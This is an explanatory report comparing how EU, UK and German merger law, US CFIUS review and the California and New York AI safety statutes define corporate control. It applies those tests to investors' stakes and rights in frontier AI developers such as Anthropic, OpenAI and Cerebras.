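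The Commission is revising how it judges mergers, but not how it defines control. Its *Review of the Merger Guidelines* (2026) presents draft guidelines of 30 April on mergers' effects on competition. Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026) quotes the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, as saying "We don't change the regulation". According to McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* (2026), the draft would have the Commission look more closely at minority shareholdings as a possible source of harm. That would affect deals already within its jurisdiction, but a minority stake that gives no control would still not be a concentration by itself.

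### The United Kingdom

British law goes lower. The Enterprise Act 2002 recognises three levels of control:

- A controlling interest normally means more than half of the votes.
- De facto control means that a holder clearly determines the company's policy without a majority, for instance because it regularly has most of the votes cast at meetings.
- Material influence means being able to influence that policy materially, even if others can outvote the holder.

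An investor that moves up a level can trigger a new review. "Policy" here covers the management of the business, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives.

According to the law firm Willkie, acquiring a stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence, and a smaller stake can do so when combined with something else, such as a board seat. The 25% level matters because British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, which they use for major steps such as changing their constitution. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may examine any holding of 15% or more, and occasionally a smaller one. It considers how the remaining shares are distributed, how many shareholders usually vote, what special rights the investor has and whether the investor has people on the board. It also considers whether the investor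 knows the industry well enough for other shareholders to follow its lead, and whether it has financial or commercial arrangements with the company.

BSkyB, a satellite broadcaster, bought 17.9% of its rival ITV for £940 million in November 2006. It had no seat on ITV's board, but the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, found that it had material influence over ITV. BSkyB was ITV's largest stockholder and an experienced broadcaster, and many other holders did not vote. BSkyB could block a special resolution whenever turnout fell below about 71.6%, because its votes would then exceed a quarter of those cast. Blocking one could have prevented ITV from raising money in the way it preferred. The government ordered BSkyB to reduce its holding to below 7.5%, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of material influence in 2010.

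EU and UK authorities both considered Ryanair's shareholding in Aer Lingus, its Irish rival, and reached different results. Ryanair began buying the shares in 2006 and eventually held 29.8%. The European Commission blocked its full takeover bid in 2007. Aer Lingus then asked the Commission to make Ryanair sell its minority stake, but the Commission said it had no power to do so because the stake did not give Ryanair control. The EU's General Court agreed in 2010.

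In 2013 the Competition Commission found that Ryanair had material influence over Aer Lingus and ordered it to cut its holding to 5%. Ryanair had no board seat, and Aer Lingus's managers openly resisted it. But its 29.8% stake let it block a special resolution at any turnout, which made it harder for Aer Lingus to raise capital. The stake was also likely to deter other airlines from merging with Aer Lingus. Ryanair's power to block special resolutions helped establish UK jurisdiction, although EU law treats vetoes over capital and the company's constitution as ordinary minority protection.

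For a deal that gives one company material influence over another to be reviewed, it must also meet one of three tests, according to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*. These are based on turnover, the companies' share of supply in the UK, or a "hybrid" of the two. The hybrid test can apply even when the companies do not compete, so it is relevant when a cloud company invests in an AI developer. The CMA has examined several such partnerships involving Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of a deal, but it can still review one after it closes.

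In January 2026 the government proposed to make the test more predictable. The CMA can now weigh a broad and non-exhaustive range of factors, and the proposal would replace that range with a closed list (Latham & Watkins, *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime*, 2026). According to Davis Polk's *Major changes to UK merger control proposed*, the factors would stay the same and remain broad, including "consultancy arrangements". The CMA responded in March that more sweeping changes were unnecessary. The consultation did not change the test, but the government promised legislation "as soon as Parliamentary time allows" (A&O Shearman, *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*). Even if Parliament passes the proposal as drafted, a case like BSkyB's would probably come out the same way, because turnout, industry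 knowledge and the spread of shares are familiar factors.

### Germany

Under section 37 of Germany's Act against Restraints of Competition, buying shares is a concentration if it takes the investor to 25% or 50% of a company's capital or votes. Below 25%, a deal still counts if it gives the investor "competitively significant influence". For that, the investor needs other rights or circumstances that put it in a similar position to a 25% shareholder, who can normally block fundamental changes to a German stock corporation. Board seats, access to information and low turnout at shareholder meetings can all contribute. The influence must also relate to how the company competes, so a purely financial stake doesn't count.

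In 2008 the Federal Cartel Office prohibited A-TEC, an Austrian industrial group with a copper business, from holding 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. Turnout at the company's shareholder meetings was so low that A-TEC could expect to have a blocking minority. That takes a quarter of the votes cast, which a 13.75% stake provides when turnout is 55%. The stake was smaller than BSkyB's and less than half the size of the Aer Lingus stake that the European Commission had no power over.

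### Commercial policy and safety

All of these control tests concern who can shape a company's commercial behaviour, since that is what affects competition, so they cover safety only where it overlaps with commerce. Under the European Commission's notice, a veto can give its holder joint control only if it relates to commercial strategy, senior appointments, the budget or the business plan. An investor whose only special right is to approve changes to a developer's safety framework could stop the company from tightening a testing rule, but would probably not have decisive influence. The UK's broader idea of policy might cover that right, but nobody seems to have tested this.

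The rights that give an investor control under merger law can overlap heavily with power over safety decisions. A right to approve each new model before release is close to a veto over new product lines, and the Commission already treats such vetoes as potentially important in innovative markets. An investor that can reject the budget can also refuse to pay for another three months of testing. A finding of control is therefore fairly good evidence that an investor could put pressure on a safety decision, unless the company has shielded those decisions from the investor's influence.

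A finding of no control means only that the investor's influence over commercial policy fell short of one legal threshold, based on the rights and relationships the authority examined. The authority did not need to ask who could shorten a safety test, and it usually does not check how the investor behaves later. If the investor warns a year later that it will skip the next funding round unless a model ships by June, it may override a safety decision without acquiring any new right for the authority to review.

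## How does US foreign-investment review decide who controls a company?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. CFIUS considers who could obtain a company's technology or data, or interfere with its operations, whereas competition authorities look at commercial policy. Its definition of control is broad, and since 2020 it has also been able to review some investments that give the investor no control.

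CFIUS can review only deals involving a "foreign person", which means a foreign national, government or company, or any business that one of them controls. A fund incorporated in Delaware is a foreign person if a foreign government controls it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are not foreign persons, so CFIUS cannot review their investments in AI developers.

A review ordinarily takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. CFIUS can then clear the deal, attach conditions to it, or refer it to the President, who alone can block a deal or order the investor to sell. Few cases reach the President, because the parties usually withdraw once they learn that CFIUS objects. CFIUS can also act on a deal that closed without its being told. Kunlun, a Chinese games company, took over the dating app Grindr between 2016 and 2018 without seeking a review. CFIUS later objected, and Kunlun sold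 the app in 2020.

### The definition of control

The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control*, published in the government's online eCFR, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company. That power can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes. It can also come from board seats, proxies (authority to cast other holders' votes), a special share with extra rights, a contract, or a formal or informal understanding among investors to act together. The definition also covers "other means", so an unusual arrangement can count too.

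The rule sets no percentage for a dominant minority. A 30% stake would presumably be more likely to count as dominant if nobody else held more than 2% than if a founder held 51%.

Under US foreign-investment review, an investor's power over a company counts "whether or not exercised". An investor that could dismiss the chief executive has control even if it has never considered doing so. A promise to stay passive changes this only if it removes the power.

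The rule lists ten important matters and also covers similar ones. Several bear on how an AI developer handles safety: the operating budget, major spending, new lines of business, significant contracts, the closing or alteration of research facilities, and the appointment or dismissal of senior managers. Another is the company's policy on protecting non-public technical information, which would include its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Releasing a model is not on the list, but CFIUS could treat it as similarly important.

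The regulation's own examples show how little the size of a stake settles:

| Foreign investor's position | Control? |
|---|---|
| 7% of the voting shares, with a right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9%, with vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13%, with one of seven board seats and only the standard minority protections | No |
| 20%, with two of those protections and an irrevocable agreement that prevents it from controlling the company | No |
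| Five investors with 10% each, who financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block | Yes, together |
| The same five investors with no arrangement to act together | No |

The case of the 9% investor is the most relevant to an AI developer. An investor that can stop a board from dismissing the chief executive can protect one who wants to release a model over directors' objections.

An investor may hold any of six protections without having control on that account:

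- a veto over selling or pledging substantially all of the company's assets, or over voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation;
- a veto over contracts with majority investors or their affiliates;
- a veto over guaranteeing those investors' obligations;
- a right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution;
- a veto over changes to the existing rights of its own class of stock;
- a veto over charter amendments on any of these subjects.

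This list is narrower than the protections investors often negotiate. The European Commission treats a veto over capital increases as ordinary minority protection, but CFIUS's list has no general veto over issuing new shares, and the rule's definition of control includes issuing shares among the important matters. CFIUS judges unlisted protections case by case, so a foreign investor with a common venture-capital veto, such as one over any new share class, can't be sure that CFIUS will find it lacks control.

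Holdings of 10% or less get special treatment, which lawyers sometimes call a 10% safe harbor, but only if the investor holds them solely as a passive investment. An investor with the right to appoint even one director does not qualify.

### Small stakes that CFIUS can still review

A covered investment is a foreign investment that gives no control but comes with rights that concern CFIUS. Congress created the category in a 2018 law, which the Treasury implemented through *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (Federal Register, 2020). The category includes only investments in what the rules call a TID US business, one that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Some investors from close allies, such as Britain and Australia, are exempt.

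Under the definition that FindLaw reproduces, the investment must give the investor at least one of these:

1. Access to important technical information that is not public. Financial results do not count, and neither does a bare notice that the company has finished a prototype.
2. A seat on the board, a place as an observer at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone to the board.
3. Involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

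The regulations define involvement broadly. In CustomsMobile's copy, it includes giving input into a final decision or advising the person who makes it. Substantive decisions include corporate strategy, research budgets and cybersecurity rules. If a foreign investor had a contractual right to comment before a developer released a controlled technology, CFIUS could review the investment, even though the developer could ignore every comment and the investor would have no control under Delaware or EU law.

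There is no minimum stake, and several examples in the regulations involve stakes of 4% or 5%. The investor doesn't need voting rights either, because the regulations define an investment as acquiring any equity interest.

CFIUS can also step in when an existing investor gains new rights. For example, if a foreign company buys 10% of a US business with no special rights and later receives a board seat, CFIUS can review the change. This closes part of the gap in merger law, where authorities usually stop reviewing a deal once it is done. But an investor that only threatens to skip the next funding round has gained no new right, so the provision would not obviously apply.

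Foreign money invested through an American venture fund often escapes review. A limited partner supplies money to a fund but doesn't run it. In an example in the eCFR, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory board without making a covered investment, as long as it doesn't control the fund and gets no technical information, board rights or involvement at the company the fund invests in.

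### Is a frontier developer a sensitive business, and must its investors file?

A frontier developer very likely qualifies because it collects sensitive personal data. Identifiable information about people's physical or mental health counts as sensitive if a company has collected it on more than one million people within the past year. Users tell chatbots a great deal about their health, so a service with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly exceeds that threshold. The threshold does not apply if a company tailors products to national-security agencies, as Anthropic has done with its Claude Gov models. A separate category for chat messages covers only services whose primary purpose is to let users communicate with each other, which probably excludes ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

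The technology route is less certain. Critical technologies are, broadly, those under certain export controls. The Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models under such controls in January 2025, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A developer may still qualify through something else it makes. OpenAI, for instance, has been designing AI chips with Broadcom, and advanced chips are subject to export controls.

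The distinction matters because most CFIUS filings are voluntary, and data alone seldom makes one mandatory. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file at least 30 days before closing in two situations.

One rule requires the parties to file if a single foreign state has a substantial interest in an investor that acquires a substantial interest in a TID business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold at 25% of the votes for the investor's stake in the business and 49% for the state's stake in the investor. At a developer worth $500 billion, 25% of the ordinary shares would cost $125 billion, so sovereign funds can invest very large sums without reaching the 25% threshold.

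The other filing requirement concerns critical technologies and sets no minimum stake in the business. It applies when the business would need a US license to export its technology to the investor and the deal either gives the investor control or is a covered investment. A foreign shareholder with 25% of the investor can also trigger the requirement if the business would need a license to export the technology to that shareholder's country. The exemptions include one for technology that qualifies for certain export-license exceptions. A 4% investor with an observer seat might therefore have to file if the developer designs controlled chips, but not if it is sensitive only because of its users' health data, although CFIUS could review either investment.

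### G42 and Cerebras

The best-documented case of state-linked money in this industry involves Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a deal worth more than $20 billion to supply compute to OpenAI, a frontier developer.

Cerebras's earlier growth depended on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the *Risk Factors* in Cerebras's 2024 prospectus, G42 supplied 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock, which would have given it a stake of more than 5% (XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*).

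The two companies notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then changed the deal to non-voting shares and asked in September 2024 to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over non-voting securities. Cerebras's stock-market listing stalled, and in late March 2025 CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) still described the review as unfinished. On 31 March Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale, and CFIUS did not immediately comment (NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*). The company said it had resolved "all open issues" (Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*, 2025).

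The companies' argument was weaker than it sounds because votes are only one source of control. A non-voting holder can still make a covered investment if it gets technical information, an observer seat or a say in research. If G42's shares carried none of these rights, the companies may have been right. The clearance doesn't show whether they were, because CFIUS gave no public reasons.

The public record doesn't show whether CFIUS attached conditions to the Cerebras deal. The Next Web (2026) wrote that clearance came after G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to take non-voting shares. That order may be correct, but it doesn't mean CFIUS demanded either step. The companies had switched to non-voting shares months earlier, as part of their case for avoiding review. G42 did sign a national security agreement with the US government and cut its ties with Huawei, the Chinese technology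 company, but CP24 links both steps to Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42.

G42's current stake in Cerebras is unclear. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, but a little over four months later The Next Web wrote that G42 still had an economic stake. Cerebras still has a class of non-voting stock that converts into ordinary shares with one vote each. Converting it would bring little power, because a class held by founders and early holders has 20 votes a share and was due to have about 99.2% of the votes after the listing.

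### Gulf money in the model developers

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it held about 8% of Anthropic. In March 2024 its bankruptcy estate agreed to sell roughly two-thirds of that stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. Press reports said that the shares were non-voting and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. If so, Anthropic itself chose to exclude those buyers, and the exclusion is not evidence of CFIUS action.

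Gulf funds have since invested in the three best-known American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and joined an Anthropic funding round in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

No CFIUS decision on any of these investments is publicly known. That is weak evidence about what happened, because federal law keeps filings confidential. The investors may have filed and won clearance, perhaps with conditions, or they may have accepted such limited rights that they had nothing to file.

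### What conditions can do for safety

When CFIUS finds a risk that does not justify blocking a deal, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions. At an AI developer, these could bar an investor's staff from accessing model weights and source code, exclude the investor's board nominee from technical discussions, or require an outside monitor. CFIUS can also penalize breaches. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violating such an agreement.

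Conditions of approval can give the government power over a company's decisions. To win approval for its purchase of U.S. Steel in June 2025, Nippon Steel gave the US government a "golden share" with vetoes over decisions such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. CFIUS could in principle seek a similar share in an AI developer, but only to address a national-security risk that the foreign investment creates.

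That limit keeps most safety decisions outside CFIUS's work. Restricting access to weights overlaps with the security part of a developer's safety framework, and refusing an investor any say over research removes one way for the investor to press for an early release. But CFIUS does not enforce the framework. If a developer with a foreign investor cut its testing period from three months to one, CFIUS would have no general power to restore it, and the developer would still be complying with a condition that kept the investor away from the weights.

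## Would the same investor count as a controller under all three tests?

The same investor may not count as a controller under all three tests, because each test depends on different rights. Suppose two unlisted Delaware developers each have seven directors and one unusual holder. Holder A is a cloud company that owns 27% of its developer's equity, all in non-voting shares. It can send an observer to board meetings and veto the developer's sale, and it has a ten-year contract as the developer's only supplier of computing power. Holder B has no economic interest in its developer but owns one special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. A resembles the cloud companies that invest in AI developers, and B resembles the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.

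| Test | Does A control its developer? | Does B control its developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's 2025 definition | No: it has no votes and chooses no directors | Yes: it elects a majority of the board |
| US merger filing rule | No: it has no votes and names no directors | Yes: its one share counts as 57.1% of the voting securities |
| EU merger law | Probably not: it can veto a sale but not the budget or business plan | Yes: it appoints most of the board |
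| UK merger law (material influence) | Quite possibly: the contract, observer and veto count together | Yes: it can shape policy through the board |
| CFIUS, if the holder is foreign | Uncertain, but the observer seat allows a review anyway | Yes: a special share counts even if B never uses it |

B's 57.1% comes from a formula that FTC staff applied to a similar company (FTC, 2013). One investor held about 46% of that company's common stock and all of the class of shares that elected five of the nine directors. The company's lawyer thought nobody had control. The staff multiplied the investor's portion of its class (100%) by the class's portion of the board (five-ninths) and got 55.56%. For B, the same formula gives 100% times four-sevenths, or 57.1%. B might still not have to file, because filing depends on what the securities are worth, and a share with no claim on profits may be worth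 very little.

In the EU, B could control the developer without there being a merger to review. According to the European Commission (2008), a merger requires that whoever acquires control be a business or already control one. If B is a trust with no other business, its new power over the developer would not normally count as a merger. UK law likewise requires two businesses to come under common ownership or control.

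A's cloud contract counts for more in the EU than in Delaware. The Commission accepts that a contract alone can transfer control if it lasts long enough and hands over the management and resources of the business. It has accepted an eight-year agreement and rejected a period of three years, so ten years is probably long enough. But A only supplies machines, and the developer still runs its own business. Similarly, the Commission's view is that a franchisor does not normally control a franchisee, even if it owns essential parts of the assets. A's main risk of being found a controller comes from the exception for economic dependence, because A has both a long supply contract and a large shareholding.

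The UK result is harder to predict. A's 27% stake would not help it block a special resolution, since the shares have no votes. But Paul Hastings' *UK government launches consultation to refine competition regime* lists the factors ministers want to put into statute, including veto rights, access to confidential strategic information and commercial arrangements. A has a veto and a commercial arrangement, and its observer probably sees confidential strategy. The CMA might therefore still have jurisdiction over A's investment under the proposed reform.

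For CFIUS, the wording of A's veto matters. The eCFR lists minority protections that do not by themselves give an investor control, including a veto over selling substantially all of a company's assets. The list does not include a veto over a merger, which the same rule counts among a company's important matters. A veto over "a sale of the company" usually covers both, so CFIUS would have to judge it case by case. Even if CFIUS found no control, it could review A's investment because of the observer seat, as long as the developer counts as a sensitive business.

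### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose A's shares carried 27% of the votes. A would still fall short of Delaware's one-third minimum and the 50% in the US filing rule. In the EU, A would have a majority of the votes cast whenever turnout fell below 54%, so it could have sole control if the other holders were scattered and seldom voted. In the UK, A could block special resolutions, which would probably be enough to meet the test. CFIUS might treat A as a dominant minority. If a foreign state owned 49% or more of A, a CFIUS filing would be mandatory.

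A veto over the annual budget would usually make investor A a controller under EU rules, and very likely under CFIUS's rules too, but not under Delaware's 2025 definition or the US filing rule.

If the board grew to eight and A could name four directors, the two most mechanical tests would give different results. A would count as a controller under the US filing rule, which requires only half the board, but not under the Delaware Code, which requires a majority of the directors or of their votes. A would probably have control under EU law too, because its four directors could block any decision that needed a majority.

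Removing A's observer seat might not end CFIUS's power to review the investment. Access to non-public technical information is also enough to allow a review, and a company that hosts a model's weights might have that access. Gaining a new right can matter more than buying more shares. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign investor holds a 4% stake with observer rights, which CFIUS has already finished reviewing. The investor then buys another 5% with no new rights, and the second purchase is not a covered investment.

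B's results depend on how many directors it can appoint. If it could appoint only three of the seven, it would no longer meet Delaware's definition, and its result under the FTC formula would drop to 42.9%. CFIUS could still review B's position if the developer were a sensitive business. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) limits covered investments to businesses where the foreign holder has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to appoint more than half the board, and B would be within that limit with three directors.

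A company's charter can also give some directors more than one vote. If B's three directors had two votes each and the other four had one, B's directors would cast six of the board's ten votes, making B a controlling stockholder under Delaware law again. The FTC formula counts directors, not their votes, so its result would stay at 42.9%.

In October 2024, FTC staff confirmed that a contractual right to appoint directors does not give the holder control under the US filing rule if the holder shares that right or needs another stockholder's approval. B would therefore not have control if it held its power by contract and the founders could reject its choices. The result is less clear if B's power came from a special share, because B would still own the voting security. These staff opinions are informal and may not reflect the Commission's own position.

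### Why the answers differ

Delaware courts have a reason to define "controller" narrowly. Controllers have legal duties, so under a loose definition, ordinary investors could be sued over deals they had only influenced.

In merger law, a finding of control only opens a review. If a test finds control too readily, the parties mostly face delay and extra fees, so the EU and UK can use broader tests. The US filing rule defines control more narrowly because companies must apply it themselves before closing, and a fixed percentage is much easier to apply than "decisive influence". The European Commission has explained that it can consider an existing minority stake, even one that gives no control, when it reviews a separate acquisition of control. If A later bought a rival developer, the Commission could consider A's 27% stake in that review.

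CFIUS is concerned with what a foreign holder could do or learn, particularly if relations between governments worsened, so unused powers and mere access matter to it.

### What AI safety statutes mean by control

AI safety statutes use control to decide whose revenue counts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.

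New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text has the same definition of an affiliate and the same $500 million threshold (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed that text on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The earlier version defined large developers by computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

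California's act requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments for the public, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

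Suppose a developer has trained a qualifying model and earned $180 million last year. Its status then depends on who controls it:

| Situation | Revenue counted | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A has $90 billion in revenue but no control | $180 million | No |
| A has the same revenue and does control the developer | $90.18 billion | Yes |
| B controls the developer and has no revenue | $180 million | No |
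| B also controls a chip designer with $340 million in revenue | $520 million | Yes |

If A controls the developer, all of A's revenue counts, not just 27% of it. B clearly controls the developer, but that makes no difference unless B also controls a company with enough revenue. This test uses control as a rough measure of resources. California's act describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced", but revenue may not reflect all their resources. A developer that has raised $5 billion but has no revenue may not have to publish a framework if none of its investors controls it.

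Neither statute defines control, but US law has at least two definitions that could fit. The federal merger filing rule, *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions*, uses the statutes' phrases "controlled by" and "under common control with", and sets the threshold at 50%. Federal securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same words as the AI statutes. They define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means, and California's Corporations Code has a similar definition.

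Under either definition, B has control and A, with its original rights, probably doesn't. If A gained a veto over the budget, it would still lack control under the merger rule, but a regulator could argue that it had control under the securities definition. Whether the $180 million developer had to publish a safety framework would then depend on which definition a court borrowed. A court seems more likely to borrow the securities definition because its wording is closer, but a developer can't be sure.

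Legislatures can define control more specifically. Under US banking law, as the Federal Reserve describes it, a company has control if it holds 25% of any class of voting securities, controls the election of most directors, or exercises a controlling influence. B would meet the first condition with its single share, because that share is the whole of one voting class.

The AI statutes also leave unclear whether a company's revenue counts for a year before it became an affiliate. If A gained control in March 2027, the developer couldn't tell from the statutes whether to include A's 2026 revenue. The statutes also have no rule for sales between affiliates. Suppose $60 million of the chip designer's $340 million in revenue came from the developer. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $520 million, but ordinary group accounts would remove the internal sales and leave $460 million, below the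 threshold.

California and New York may soon clarify some of this. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favor a fixed percentage over an open-ended test of influence. The department is not required to review the definition of an affiliate, but it could probably do so as part of the same review. In New York, the new office that will administer the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it, so it may be able to define control without new legislation.

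New York will also require large developers to disclose their owners. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more, as well as some former owners. For a public company, the threshold is 50%. A would therefore appear on the list while its developer was private, but might not after the developer went public. B might never appear, because it has no equity and the act does not specify whether an "interest" means equity or votes.

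Even if A controlled the developer, the duty to follow the framework would still fall on the developer. If A used its budget veto to stop a test that the developer had promised in its framework, the developer would face the penalty. New York's act leaves the developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for any resulting harm, but it does not require A to allow the test.

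## What rights do minority investors in AI developers hold?

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, whose holders get their money back before other stockholders if the company fails or is sold, and they negotiate further rights. The usual rights do not mention safety, but some can still affect a safety decision, mostly by making a delay more expensive.

### The usual rights

The right to elect a director gives an investor's nominee a vote on the board and access to the board's information. That director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, not just to the investor. On a seven-member board, the nominee's vote is decisive only if the other six directors split evenly, in which case it can determine whether the board reverses a release.

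Investors' vetoes typically cover winding up or selling the company, creating a new class of shares, and changing the charter in ways that hurt their own class. The veto over new shares matters most for safety, because a developer that holds back a model may have to raise money by issuing shares to replace the lost revenue. A veto over a sale would seldom matter for safety, but it could affect a promise OpenAI made in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), and would help it instead. If that help took the form of a merger, investors with this veto could block it.

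Information rights usually cover regular accounts and the annual budget. They don't let an investor block a decision, but an investor who sees in the budget that a product's revenue is now expected two quarters later can object before the delay is final.

A board observer can attend meetings, and usually speak, but cannot vote. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. An observer can argue against a delay and report to the investor, which may have other ways to pressure the developer.

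Anti-dilution terms protect an investor if the company later sells shares more cheaply. They lower the price at which preferred stock converts into ordinary shares, so the investor gets more of them. A common formula is:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the new sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually bought. Suppose a developer with 100 million shares halts a model, its value falls, and it raises $1.2 billion at $60 a share, down from $100. B is 12 million and C is 20 million, so the conversion price falls to about $93.33. An investor with 10 million preferred shares can then convert them into about 10.7 million ordinary shares. Under a full ratchet, a harsher version of the term, the conversion price would fall to $60 and the investor would get about 16.7 million.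 Founders and employees bear most of the dilution, which gives them a reason to avoid a halt, but the investor cannot use the term to forbid one.

Some charters also contain a "no impairment" clause, which bars the company from getting around the charter's specific terms. The NVCA, the US venture-capital trade association, warns in its model charter that disgruntled minority investors can use such a clause to bring claims when they have no specific veto. Delaware courts read these clauses narrowly, so an investor who used one to challenge a safety delay would probably lose.

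Redemption rights let an investor demand its money back after a set date or event, and some investors can convert their shares into debt instead. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round reportedly had such a right, tied to the company's restructuring. These rights give an investor real leverage only if the developer would struggle to pay.

### The director Anthropic's preferred stockholders elected

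Before its listing, Anthropic gave investors one of its seven board seats. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post based on the company's certificate of incorporation. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the other four seats.

Under the September 2026 certificate, the preferred director had little power to block decisions. The board could vote by simple majority to issue shares it already had authority to issue. If the director withheld approval from certain share issues, such as those under a new employee option plan, the company could still go ahead, but the preferred stockholders' anti-dilution protection would apply. The certificate gave the director no other special power.

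Earlier versions went further by requiring approval from either the preferred director or 61% of the directors then serving for certain matters, which were listed in an unpublished agreement with investors. On a full board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have overruled the preferred director on their own. With one seat empty, four votes out of six would have been enough.

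By October 2026, the preferred director's ordinary vote probably mattered more than any special right. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left six directors. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the two Amodeis had opposed them, the trust's directors would have won 4–2 with the preferred director's support. Without it, the vote would have been tied 3–3, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

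### Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Class N shares

After the November 2026 listing, investors no longer had their own board seat. The trust elects four directors, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote in which the founders' special share has a majority (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, do not take part in that vote because they own Class N shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class N the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law generally requires one when a charter amendment would worsen a class's rights. Amazon and Google could therefore vote against an amendment that cut their claim on profits, but they could not use that right to stop a safety test.

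*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. An earlier filing had projected 14.7% and 13.7%, according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Google's stake was lower than projected partly because Anthropic sold more stock than planned, and partly because Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares at the final price of $83, rather than the 135 million it would have bought at $74.

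Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks running the offering had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them, which shrank both stakes a little more. That leaves Amazon with about 14.5% and Google with about 13.3%, based on the prospectus share counts in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Amazon's stake could grow to 23.6% of the company, on the prospectus's figures, because it also holds notes (a form of debt) that convert into another 1.55 billion Class N shares. A 12% ownership cap limits how many notes can convert at a time. Amazon already owns more than 12% of the outstanding shares, so the cap presumably uses a different count. Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing, but because that choice is Amazon's, the cap does not reliably limit its stake.

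Cape Fear Advisors point out that any of Amazon's convertible notes still unconverted at maturity are repayable in cash. This gives Amazon little leverage. The remaining notes have roughly $5.2 billion of principal but would convert into about $128 billion of stock at $83 a share, so Amazon would much rather convert them, and Anthropic could easily repay them from the proceeds of its listing.

Amazon still has a strong financial interest in Anthropic's decisions. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, so a pause that cut the share price by 5% would cost it about $8 billion on paper. The shares themselves give Amazon no way to avoid that loss, apart from selling them.

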